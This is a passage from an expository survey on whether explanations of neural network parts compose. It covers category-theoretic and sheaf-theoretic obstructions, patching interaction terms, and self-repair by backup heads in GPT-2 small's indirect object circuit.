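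In the left half, the input reaches only point 1. In the right half, only point 3 reaches the output. To join these summaries, we look for a boundary point that the input reaches on the left and that reaches the output on the right. There is none, so the joined summaries contain no connection at all. But the joined graph does have a path. It goes from the input to point 1 in the left half, from 1 to 2 in the right half, back through the left half from 2 to 3, and from 3 to the output in the right half. With $R$ for reachability,

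$$R(G) \mathbin{;} R(H) = \varnothing, \qquad R(G \mathbin{;} H) = \{(\text{input}, \text{output})\}.$$

Reachability is therefore lax but not strong, and no rule for joining the summaries can recover the reachability of the whole. If we delete the link between 2 and 3 from the left half, its reachability relation stays the same, since the input still reaches only point 1, but the path through the whole disappears. The two assemblies have identical summaries of their parts but different reachability overall, which is the general test for a property that is not compositional.

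Puca and colleagues remove the obstruction by merging points 1 and 3 in the left half, so that the input reaches both. The joined summaries then contain the connection from input to output, as the joined graph does. Puca and colleagues also prove that a modification of this kind, which preserves links and interfaces, keeps every fact that the joined summaries already captured. But it can also create a new fact that is absent from the joined summaries, as happens when the link between 2 and 3 is added to a left half that lacked it.

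Merging two points gives a different system, which is usually not what someone explaining an existing network wants. The other remedy is to record more, so that each half's summary lists the connections among all its inputs and outputs, including those from one output to another. The left summary then contains the connection 2–3 and the right one contains 1–2, and chaining them recovers the whole path. This is the same remedy as recording inductance along with frequency in the electrical example.

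The example carries over to transformers only for some ways of dividing them. If you cut a transformer between two layers, information crosses the cut once in a single run, because it moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If you instead separate the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit from the rest of the network, information can leave the circuit, pass through an MLP and return at a later head. A summary of which circuit heads feed directly into which others would miss that route.

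### Missed facts and ambiguities

When the arrow from joined summaries to the whole is an ordinary function, it can fail to be reversible in two ways. There may be a missed fact, which is a fact about the whole that does not come from any pair of summaries. There may also be an ambiguity, where two different pairs of summaries yield the same whole, so the parts cannot be recovered from it.

Puca and colleagues collect the missed facts in what they call the zeroth homotopy poset and the ambiguities in the first homotopy poset. A poset, or partially ordered set, is a collection in which some members rank below others. The names come from topology, where similar constructions record the separate pieces of a space and the loops in it.

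For example, the function that sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, where the possible results are 0, 1, 2 and 3, misses 2 and 3. Its zeroth poset has one element that stands for "no obstruction" and twelve others, which are all the sets of results that contain 2 or 3. The smallest of these are {2} and {3}. The set {2, 3} ranks above both, since anything that removed it would remove them too. The smallest obstructions in this ranking therefore show exactly which results the function misses. Similarly, if a function sends both 0 and 1 to the same result, the first poset records that these inputs have become indistinguishable.

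In the graph example, the zeroth poset contains a single obstruction, the connection from input to output. The first poset is always trivial there because the arrow only means that one list of connections is contained in another. The arrow gives no information about which other pairs of summaries would have joined to the same list, so whether the posets detect an ambiguity depends on how one sets up the comparison.

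Quantum mechanics supplies an example with obstructions of both types. Suppose that the state of system A is a pair of numbers $(a_1, a_2)$ and the state of system B is a pair $(b_1, b_2)$. Joining the states gives a table of products:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a_1 b_1 & a_1 b_2 \\ a_2 b_1 & a_2 b_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In any such table, the two diagonal entries have the same product as the other two. Quantum mechanics also allows the joint state with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere (up to an overall scale). Its diagonal product is 1 and its other product is 0, so no choice of states for A and B can produce it. Joint states that can't be produced from states of A and B are called entangled, and each one is a smallest obstruction in the zeroth poset. The ambiguity arises because doubling both of A's numbers and halving both of B's leaves the table unchanged.

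Puca and colleagues regard entanglement as a resource that classical physics lacks, so they do not consider it a defect. Here, their result about modified parts becomes the familiar fact that acting on A and B separately cannot entangle an unentangled state.

Puca and colleagues acknowledge that the posets contain only information already in the systems and their descriptions. The posets turn the verdict "lax but not strong" into an itemised list. Both of the paper's worked examples are small enough to check by hand, and Puca and colleagues call them proofs of concept, so it is unclear how readable the list would be for a system with millions of parts.

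### Two illustrations from neural networks

The following two examples are only meant to show how the two types of failure could look in a trained network. Both are far simpler than such a network, and neither comes from Puca and colleagues.

Suppose that one layer makes two copies of a number $x$, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other:

$$x \;\mapsto\; (x, x) \;\mapsto\; x - x = 0.$$

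We can describe each layer by which of its inputs influence which of its outputs. In the first layer, $x$ influences both copies. In the second, both copies influence the output. If we join these summaries, we conclude that $x$ influences the output, but the output is always zero. The joined summaries contain a false connection, whereas in the graph example they missed a true one. Influence is oplax here. The joined list includes every real influence of $x$, since each must pass through some intermediate value, but it can also include influences that cancel.

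Again, no rule for joining the lists would help, because the lists of influences are the same when the second layer adds the copies and the output is $2x$. Recording the strength and sign of each influence solves the problem in this example, because the two routes that cancel have strengths 1 and −1, which sum to zero. This always works for purely linear layers, since it amounts to multiplying their matrices. With nonlinear layers, the strengths depend on the input, so a single number per connection is not enough. Partial cancellation also occurs in language models. In the indirect object circuit, the name movers raise the right answer's logit while the negative name movers lower it, so we can know that a head affects the answer without knowing how much of its effect remains.

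The second illustration is an ambiguity. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the sum by a positive number $c$ therefore multiplies the output by $c$, and dividing the neuron's output weight by $c$ cancels the change:

$$v \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b) = \frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w \cdot x + c\,b).$$

Here $w$ is the input weights, $b$ is the bias (a constant added to the sum) and $v$ is the output weight. A neuron with no bias, an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3 makes the same contribution as one with weights of 20 and 0.3. Attention heads allow a wider range of weight changes that leave the output the same. If we ignore biases, the matrix that reads information from a position and the matrix that writes it elsewhere affect the output only through their product.

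This ambiguity does not affect composition, because either description yields the right whole, but it is a problem for someone trying to infer the parts from the whole. A researcher who ranked neurons by the size of their input weights would get an order that depends partly on an accident of training, and could get a different order from a network that behaves identically on every input. Researchers usually avoid this by adopting a convention, such as scaling every neuron's input weights to length one before comparing them.

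### Generative effects

Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*, approached the same problem from the study of contagion and cascading failures. They call the description a veil, because it conceals part of a system, and they call what remains visible the phenome. Write $s \vee s'$ for two systems joined together and $\phi$ for the veil. A generative effect occurs when joining the two phenomes does not give the phenome of the joined system:

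$$\phi(s) \vee \phi(s') \;\neq\; \phi(s \vee s').$$

Adam and Dahleh require that enlarging a system never removes anything visible, so everything in the joined phenomes is also visible in the joined system. A generative effect is therefore always something visible in the joined system that the joined phenomes leave out, like the missing path in the open graph.

One example is a contagion among three points, which start out white and each turn black once enough of their neighbours are black. The veil hides the rules and shows only which points end up black. On its own, system A leaves all three points white, while system B turns only the left one black. When the systems are joined, the black left point triggers a rule in A that turns the right point black. The left and right points together then trigger a rule in B that turns the middle one black. The veiled description of A shows only that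 no points turn black, so it omits the rule that A contributes to this result.

The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small are similar, because their ability to take over stays concealed until someone removes the name movers. (The comparison is loose, because removing a head is not the same operation as joining two systems.)

Adam and Dahleh insist that generative effects depend on the veil and are not a property of the system. These effects arise only when the veil hides something but not everything, since a veil that hides everything leaves nothing to mispredict. Calling a network compositional or non-compositional is therefore incomplete without naming the description. But interpretability researchers can't simply pick a veil that avoids the problem, because the descriptions they want hide some things and keep others.

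In a companion paper, *On the mathematical structure of cascade effects and emergent phenomena*, Adam and Dahleh (2019) argue that the structure behind these effects is a Galois connection, a matched pair of maps. Here, one map takes each system to its visible features, and the other takes any set of visible features to the simplest system that would explain them.

Adam and Dahleh's most constructive idea is that one can sometimes recover the lost information without recording everything. For example, on three points $a$, $b$ and $c$, one graph links $a$ to $b$ and another links $b$ to $c$. The only visible feature is whether a path connects $a$ to $c$. Neither graph has such a path, but the joined graph does. They translate each graph into a vector space in which every link makes its two ends equal, then use the snake lemma, a standard result, to relate the spaces for the two graphs to the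 space for the joined one.

For this example, the result comes down to counting. For each graph, let $k$ be 1 if a path connects $a$ to $c$ and 0 otherwise, and let $r$ be the number of connected groups of points that contain neither $a$ nor $c$. Then

$$k_{\text{joined}} - r_{\text{joined}} = (k_1 - r_1) + (k_2 - r_2) - (k_{\text{shared}} - r_{\text{shared}}),$$

where the last term refers to whatever the two graphs have in common. Here they share no links, so $b$ stands alone in the shared part and $r_{\text{shared}} = 1$. All the other numbers on the right are zero. The right side is therefore 1, and since $k$ can't exceed 1 and $r$ can't be negative, the joined graph must have a path. The visible features alone gave no hint of this, and the extra count $r$ was enough.

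Adam and Dahleh note that in most cases the extra objects and the phenomes together are not enough to reconstruct the original systems. This is encouraging because the missing information can be much smaller than a full description. Applying this to a neural network would first require finding a suitable way to translate its parts into vector spaces and a useful veil, which are the hard steps.

### Constraints that hold in pairs but not all together

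Three or more parts can also fail to fit together even when every pair does. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ each be 0 or 1, with the constraints $A \neq B$, $B \neq C$ and $C \neq A$. Any two of these constraints can hold together. For example, $A = 0$, $B = 1$, $C = 0$ satisfies the first two. But because there are only two values, the first two constraints force $A$ and $C$ to be equal, which violates the third.

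*Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) retells a story built on this pattern. A seer tests his daughter's suitors with three boxes, each either empty or holding a gem. A suitor predicts which boxes are full, and the seer then has him open two that he predicted would be both full or both empty. With three boxes, there is always such a pair. Yet whichever pair the suitor opens, one box is full and the other is empty, so every suitor fails. No way of placing the gems beforehand could guarantee this.

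Sheaf theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with such cases, studies when pieces of local information that agree wherever they overlap can be glued into one global whole. A sheaf is an assignment of information for which this gluing always works and gives exactly one result. *Failures of Compositionality* (Bumpus, Capucci and colleagues, 2024) separates this condition into two requirements, that at least one global result exists and that at most one does. Either can fail without the other. The paper measures failures of existence with cohomology, a set of algebraic tools for calculating how far local agreement falls short of a global solution. For some purposes, such as finding out whether a problem has a solution, only existence matters.

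In the three-box story, no whole fits the information about the pairs. Failures like this differ somewhat from what Puca and colleagues classify as missed facts, which are true of the whole but do not follow from the joined summaries.

The three constraints conflict only because they form a loop. Galmiche and colleagues prove that two systems with a common interface can run together exactly when some behaviour of one agrees with some behaviour of the other at that interface. If we treat each constraint as a system, any two of them pass this test. But joining $A \neq B$ and $B \neq C$ leaves only behaviours with $A = C$, which are incompatible with the third system. Checking every pair of parts is therefore not enough to show that all of them fit together.

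This cannot happen in a single run of a trained network, because every part takes a definite value and statements that are all true of the same run cannot contradict each other. If three explanations of a network's parts conflict in this way, at least one of them is false, or they hold on different inputs. The conflict is therefore useful evidence that something is wrong with the explanations, even if nobody yet knows which one to correct.

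### Calculations on trained networks

Nobody appears to have computed the homotopy posets for a trained network. Several researchers have computed related quantities from sheaf theory, and the results depend heavily on which descriptions of the parts they used.

Bosca and Ghrist (2026), in *Neural Networks as Local-to-Global Computations*, used complete descriptions of the parts of a feed-forward ReLU network. They treated every intermediate quantity as a point and every step of the calculation as a constraint between neighbouring points. They proved that once the input is fixed, exactly one set of values satisfies all the constraints, and these are the values the network ordinarily computes. Each constraint determines one new quantity from the previous one, so you can fill in the values from the input onwards. The matrix of constraints is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant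 is 1 whatever the weights are.

So the obstruction is zero for every such network, trained or untrained. This confirms that complete mathematical descriptions compose, but it doesn't show what a particular network has learned. The method becomes more informative when Bosca and Ghrist also fix the output to the correct label. If the network's answer is wrong, the constraints can no longer all hold, and the remaining disagreement spreads across the layers in a measurable pattern. They tested this only on small synthetic tasks, with at most 30 neurons per hidden layer, and leave open whether such measurements could locate faults in larger networks.

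Feedback can produce a real obstruction. *Sheaf Cohomology of Linear Predictive Coding Networks* (Seely, 2025) studies networks in which each layer's activations settle on a compromise between the predictions of all its neighbours. Suppose a forward connection requires $h_2 = h_1$ and a feedback connection requires $h_1 = -h_2$. Nonzero activations can satisfy either requirement alone, but only zero satisfies both, so any nonzero input leaves errors that no choice of activations can remove. In sheaf theory, these irreducible errors make up the first cohomology.

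In a ten-node network, Seely varied how far a signal rotated as it went once around each feedback loop, from no rotation to a complete reversal. All the initial weight matrices were orthonormal, so they had the same size and differed only in orientation. After 1,000 training steps, only networks with a starting rotation below 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees, had reached a validation error of 0.001 or less. Other learning rates can extend this range. The rotation around the loops made a large difference to training, and inspecting single connections would not have revealed it. But these networks were small and linear and were trained with an unusual method, and a transformer has no such feedback within a single run.

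In *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024) looked for the three-way pattern in the predictions of the language model BERT. They built sentences in which pronouns, described by pairs of adjectives, could refer to either of two nouns, and used BERT to estimate the probability of each reading. Three adjectives give three pairs, as in the story of the boxes. They checked whether a single probability distribution over all three variables could reproduce the distributions for the pairs.

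Under a sheaf-theoretic criterion, 77,118 of 51,966,480 examples (about 0.15%) had no such distribution. Under another criterion, Contextuality-by-Default, 36,938,948 (71%) had none. The criteria differ in how they allow for shifts in BERT's prediction for one variable, which can change depending on which other variable appears with it. The gap is so large that neither percentage means much without its definition. The study examines BERT's predictions for different sentences, not how its internal parts fit together.

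*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) is the closest work to everyday interpretability. Javidnia asked whether one set of features can describe a layer in all contexts. To test this, Javidnia sorted about 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B into 128 clusters and found the 32 main directions of variation within each cluster. Javidnia then translated between the directions of neighbouring clusters in two ways, first by comparing the directions themselves and then by fitting a translation to activations near the border between the clusters. The mismatch between the two translations is a kind of rotation, and Javidnia multiplied these rotations around closed loops of clusters.

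As in the three-box story, relabelling the directions within each cluster can remove the mismatches along any set of links that contains no loop, but any mismatch left on the link that closes a loop is not an artefact of labelling. On Javidnia's scale, a loop with no leftover rotation scores 0 and a random rotation scores about 1. The 84 loops in Llama averaged 0.554, compared with 0.690 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.546 for Gemma 2 2B. Replacing Llama's learned directions with random ones raised its average to 1.002.

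The directions line up much better than chance but far from perfectly, and the reason is unclear. When Javidnia dropped the links with the least reliable translations, the average for Llama fell to 0.456, though only 17 loops were left. Javidnia acknowledges that the scores depend on the choice of comparison and on the assumption that translations are linear. The random directions provide a control for the worst case, but there is no matching control with features known to fit together everywhere, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.554 comes from the model and how much from the method, which keeps only 32 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions in each cluster. The clusters are also groups of contexts rather than parts of the network, so the result is evidence about whether explanations from different inputs fit together, not explanations of heads or layers.

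## When parts act differently together than alone

The examples of lost information so far were mostly yes-or-no facts, such as whether a path connects two points. In experiments on trained networks, researchers often describe a part with a single number, the amount the output falls when they remove that part. These numbers often don't add up to the effect of removing several parts together. The difference is the parts' interaction, which researchers have measured closely in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit.

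### Interaction by inclusion and exclusion

Write $f(S)$ for the drop in the output when we remove every part in the set $S$ at once. For two parts, the interaction is

$$I(A,B) = f(A,B) - f(A) - f(B).$$

If the interaction between two parts is zero, their separate effects predict their joint effect. If it is positive, removing both parts harms performance more than the separate tests suggest, and if it is negative, less.

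Suppose the output is 1 when the network does its job and 0 when it doesn't. In an OR arrangement, either part, A or B, is enough. Removing just one has no effect, but removing both reduces the output to 0, so the interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. In an AND arrangement, the output needs both parts. Removing either one reduces the output to 0, and removing the other as well has no further effect. The separate effects therefore sum to twice the joint effect, and the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$.

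As with dormant backup heads, tests on single parts cannot tell the OR arrangement from two parts that do nothing.

For three parts, we take the joint effect and subtract everything that the single parts and the pairs already account for:

$$I(A,B,C) = f(A,B,C) - f(A,B) - f(A,C) - f(B,C) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C).$$

Suppose that any one of three parts is enough to produce a behavior. Removing one or two of them does nothing, so all three pairwise interactions are zero, but the three-way interaction is 1. An experimenter who tested every part and every pair would conclude that none of the parts matters.

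The same pattern of alternating signs, known as inclusion and exclusion, defines the interaction of a set $T$ of any size. Adding up the single effects and all the interactions then gives back the joint effect exactly:

$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|} f(R), \qquad f(S) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I(T).$$

With $n$ parts, there are $2^n - n - 1$ possible interactions, one for each set of two or more. Three parts have four. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have 67,108,837, of which 325 are pairs, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$. An explanation that had to stay accurate when any combination of heads is removed would need to account for all of these interactions, at least in total. But the count is only an upper limit. How many interactions are far from zero depends on the network, and if nearly all are close to zero, a short list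 of the large ones is enough.

Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose that two parts each add 2 to the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and nothing else contributes. Their effects add exactly in logits, but not in probabilities. The probability of the right answer is about 98% with both parts, 88% with one and 50% with neither. Removing either part alone lowers it by 10 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 48, which is an interaction of 28 points. Nearly all the experiments below use logits.

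### What patching a single part measures

Interactions between parts matter even to someone who patches one part at a time. Noising (putting a corrupted value into a clean run) and denoising (putting a clean value into a corrupted run) can lead to different conclusions about the same part. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between the two methods.

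In a transformer, the residual stream always carries other information around a part, and the neighbouring heads of the same layer add more. Call all of this the part's bypass. Write $Y(p, b)$ for the output when the part has the value $p$ and the bypass has the value $b$, with 1 for values from the clean prompt and 0 for values from the corrupted one. The later layers recalculate as usual. Noising and denoising then measure

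$$\text{NIE} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0).$$

The abbreviations come from the statistics of cause and effect, where they stand for natural and pure indirect effect. Noising is the more common way to score parts. Subtracting one line from the other gives

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}, \qquad \text{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).$$

So the usual patching score is the pure indirect effect (PIE) plus an interaction between the part and its bypass. The word "pure" is slightly misleading, since PIE measures the part's effect against a corrupted background, which is still one particular background.

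The scores can differ widely, as two heads of the indirect object circuit show. L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero) is a name mover. Restoring it in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.29, so INT is −2.28 and the head looks replaceable. L5H5 is an induction head, one of the heads that detect the repeated name. Restoring it alone raises the logit difference by 0.02, but corrupting it lowers the difference by 1.08, so INT is +1.06 and the head appears to work in sequence with other heads.

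This agrees with the binary examples, but with the signs reversed. INT is −1 if either the part or its bypass is enough, and +1 if the output needs both. The signs differ because INT measures what clean values add to the output, while $I$ measures what removals take away from it. In a system of only two parts, INT is exactly $-I$.

### When the interaction is small

The part and its bypass add their values into the same stream, so they can only interact through what the later layers do with the sum. Let $\Psi$ be the output as a function of that stream. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the part's contribution between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth $\Psi$,

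$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top} \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|.$$

Here $\nabla^2 \Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how curved $\Psi$ is, and $\bar{H}$ is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. The maximum is over the same parallelogram.

As a one-dimensional example of the formula, let $\Psi(z) = z^2$, and let the stream be 0 in the corrupted run. If the part adds $m$ and the bypass adds $b$, then INT is $(m+b)^2 - m^2 - b^2 = 2mb$, which is the second derivative, 2, times the product of the two changes. If $\Psi$ were a straight line, INT would be 0.

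The interaction is therefore zero if the two prompts give the part the same value, if they give the bypass the same value, or if the two effects add over the region in question (additive separability). Linear later layers guarantee additive separability. The interaction can also be zero when none of these conditions holds, because positive and negative curvature can cancel in the average.

The bound explains why some studies find hardly any interaction. If two prompts differ by a single word, both changes are small and so is their product. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by NIE and by PIE and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.996 for a subject-verb agreement task, where the corrupted prompt only changes a word from singular to plural. For the indirect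 object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when the prompt contained three unrelated names. The lowest correlations were 0.15 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the "greater than" task in GPT-2 XL, where the model must complete a range of years with a later year.

Choosing nearly identical prompts to make the interaction small can also hide the mechanism that the experiment was meant to find. For example, swapping the two names leaves one of them repeated, so the comparison reveals little about the heads that detect repetition. With swapped names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second when the names are unrelated.

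Neither score is a safe default, even on the more informative prompts. Ranking by NIE puts all nine heads that detect the repeated name in the top 26, but it drops the four backup heads that most resemble name movers from places 4–12 to places 15–128. Ranking by PIE keeps those backups but loses eight of the nine detectors. The name mover L9H6 ranks second by PIE but 142nd out of 144 by NIE, because corrupting it in a clean run improves the answer.

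Some models used to test interpretability methods have almost no interaction. Tracr compiles programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the right explanation in advance. It gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench collection and found that in 99 of them, INT was below 0.00001 for every part and every pair of inputs. A method that scores parts one at a time could do very well on these programs and still fail on a trained model.

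### Interactions inside the indirect object circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured interactions between heads, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with the value it takes on a matching prompt that has three unrelated names.

Ablating all 26 heads of the circuit together lowered the logit difference by 4.75. The effects of ablating each head alone sum to 5.66, so the interactions among these heads total about −0.9. This total is the net result of much larger terms with opposite signs. The four S-inhibition heads form 36 pairs with the nine heads that detect the repeated name, and all 36 interactions are negative, totaling about −3.5. They fit the AND pattern because the S-inhibition heads pass on the signal that the earlier heads produce, so ablating a head in one group reduces the effect of ablating a head in the other.

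The S-inhibition heads also form eight pairs with the two negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit. All eight interactions are positive and sum to about +2.6. They are positive because the negative name movers do less harm when an S-inhibition head is missing, not because the heads back each other up. For example, removing the negative name mover L10H7 normally improves the logit difference by 1.25, but only by 0.62 once the S-inhibition head L8H6 has been removed. A positive interaction can therefore come from either redundancy or harm that depends on another part.

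The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model find the right name when the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated, so no single number describes what they contribute to the task. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 with the circuit intact, but raised it by 1.08 with the circuit already ablated. The interaction between the two groups is the difference between these effects, −2.52. As a result, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating the circuit alone. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it isn't due to a few unusual prompts.

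MLPs interact too. On the "greater than" task in GPT-2 small, ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The original study of that circuit did not test combinations. It described the early MLPs largely as a chain, but a pure chain would have given negative interactions.

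### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers call it self-repair when a network loses a part and the remaining parts make up for some of the loss. The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found are one example. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces the later work. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that the layers of Chinchilla 7B compensate for one another, and named this the Hydra effect. Part of the effect came from late MLPs that normally erase the model's leading prediction. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed some self-repair to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and can therefore enlarge what remains after a loss. They attributed some to a small number of late neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

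Gong and colleagues measured the size of the interaction behind the backup heads, this time by setting head outputs to zero. Zeroing the three name movers one at a time lowered the logit difference by a total of 0.30, and zeroing them together lowered it by 0.28. For the eight backups, the corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.30. So each group looks nearly additive when tested by itself. But zeroing both groups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 we get by adding the eleven separate effects. If we treat each group as one part, their interaction is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$, which is larger than the two groups' own effects combined.

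Their method for finding such backups, conditional co-ablation, avoids listing all the interactions. It compares the effect of removing a head $u$ in the intact model with the effect of removing it after a known set $S$ has already gone. By the formulas above, the difference is

$$\big[f(S \cup \{u\}) - f(S)\big] - f(u) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\}),$$

which is the sum of every interaction between $u$ and any members of $S$. With three name movers, there are seven such terms, and two measurements per head give their total. (Gong and colleagues apply this to the model's logits for all tokens, and then score each head by how much the size of its effect grows.) The price is that the seven terms remain unknown individually and may partly cancel.

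With this score, a documented backup outranked another head about 94% of the time. Standard methods for scoring a head's importance in the intact model reached 67% at best. Two simpler measures did much better without removing any heads: how closely a head's activity varied with that of the name movers (93%), and how strongly it attended to the right name (96%), though the second requires knowing in advance what name movers do. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the success rate of conditional co-ablation fell to 40%, so the score depends on which heads are missing as well as how much damage their removal does. A version that kept only the pairwise interactions still reached 93%, so the many higher-order terms mattered little, at least for this purpose. That version needed about twice as many runs of the model.

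The method is less effective at picking a short list of heads, since its top eight included only four of the eight documented backups. Evidence from other settings is also mixed. The score agreed with independently measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, removing the primary heads together with the selected heads did far more damage than removing them with random heads, but a gradient method that used only the intact model did slightly better on average.

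Gong and colleagues also tracked how much each group of heads wrote directly in favour of the right name. Before the removal, the name movers contributed 2.52, the eight backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. Afterwards, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads 0.39, gains of 1.11 and 1.17. The other heads include the negative name movers, so much of the repair probably consists of heads that stop writing against the right name.

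### The case for fixed counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues give a similar explanation for self-repair in general. They argue that some later components already respond to a part in the intact model, often by opposing it, and that deleting the part removes what they were responding to without activating any dormant components.

To distinguish this from a switch that turns on after damage, they varied the damage continuously. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 6 on one prompt and 4 on another prompt with the opposite right answer. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the neuron keeps its own value of 6, 0 at the midpoint of 5, and −1 when it takes the other prompt's value of 4. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −5, far past its value on the other prompt, so it isn't a neutral way to remove the neuron. The dose from zero ablation can also vary widely between prompts, and the experimenter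 doesn't control it.

Ahmad and colleagues used a task in which four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons, the core, that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the dose on the core and measured how much each later component $r$ then contributed to the right verdict. They fitted the straight line

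$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. One neuron in the last layer of Mistral 7B has an intercept of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. Its contribution to the right verdict is therefore −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at the midpoint, and almost zero when the core's signal is fully reversed. An experimenter who neutralised the core would see this contribution rise by 0.40 and might well interpret the rise as repair.

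Of 81 components downstream of the core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The strength of the coupling, measured by the size of the slope, also correlated with how closely a component's input weights lined up with the core's output. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports the idea that the coupling exists before any ablation.

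The 68 is a count of slopes that aren't zero, not of components that obey a linear law. When Ahmad and colleagues tested the lines on held-out doses, the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model, but a curve with a quadratic term predicted the same points considerably better. Beyond $\lambda = -1$, the responses level off and the lines no longer fit. The ratio of counterweights to relays means little outside this study, because the researchers chose components that write words such as "true" and "false".

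Whether compensation is linear matters less than whether it grows smoothly from the smallest disturbance or begins only after a threshold. Gong and colleagues have independent evidence on this, although they describe it as backups waking up. They scaled the name movers down in four equal steps. The damage from removing a backup, averaged over the eight backups, rose by almost equal amounts, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, as we would expect from a standing coupling. However, both studies average over many prompts, and an average can look smooth even if each prompt has a sharp threshold at a different size of disturbance.

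### Three accounts of the same eight heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on the indirect object circuit, so there are now several measurements of the same backup heads. They used two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core and could test only heads in later layers. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The table compares the slopes from this experiment for the eight documented backups with the changes Vaidyanathan and colleagues found after ablating all three name movers. All values are in logits.

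| Backup head | Effect in the intact model (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) | Change once the name movers are gone | Slope $\gamma_r$ (Ahmad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.36 | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| L10H2 | +0.05 | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| L10H6 | +0.18 | +0.10 | −0.012 (not reliably different from zero) |
| L11H9 | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| L9H7 | +0.34 | +0.03 | out of reach |
| L10H1 | +0.11 | +0.02 | −0.004 (not reliably different from zero) |
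| L9H0 | −0.02 | +0.01 | out of reach |
| L10H10 | +0.11 | −0.02 | −0.018 |

Both studies find that L11H2 and L10H2 respond most. They also find that four of the eight heads, L10H10, L10H6, L10H1 and L9H0, respond little. This is more surprising, because Wang and colleagues had found that these four behave much like name movers, so one would expect them to take over the copying. Of these, only L10H6 gains as much as 0.1 in the table. L11H2 gains the most, and it hurts performance on the task in the intact model but helps once the name movers are removed.

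The table omits an even larger change because it belongs to a negative name mover, L10H7, whose effect went from −1.25 to +0.27 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues also found that this head's slope, −0.89, was seven times as steep as the next steepest. Earlier work had shown that the head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers are ablated. Conditional co-ablation would tend to miss this kind of repair because it looks for heads whose effects grow, and a head's effect shrinks when it suppresses less.

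The studies disagree most clearly about L10H6. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution to the right name rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after they delete the name movers. In the table it gains 0.10, and Ahmad and colleagues find no reliable response at all. These results are compatible because the studies used different methods. Gong and colleagues set all three name movers to zero and measured only what L10H6 writes directly to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced all three with values from unrelated names and measured the head's total effect, including what passes through later layers. Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover alone and gave the other two the values for the opposite name, so those heads still moved a name to the output, but it was the wrong name. A head that responds to the absence of any clear name would react to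 the first two treatments but not to the third. This explanation is a guess, because no study has changed one of these choices while holding the others fixed.

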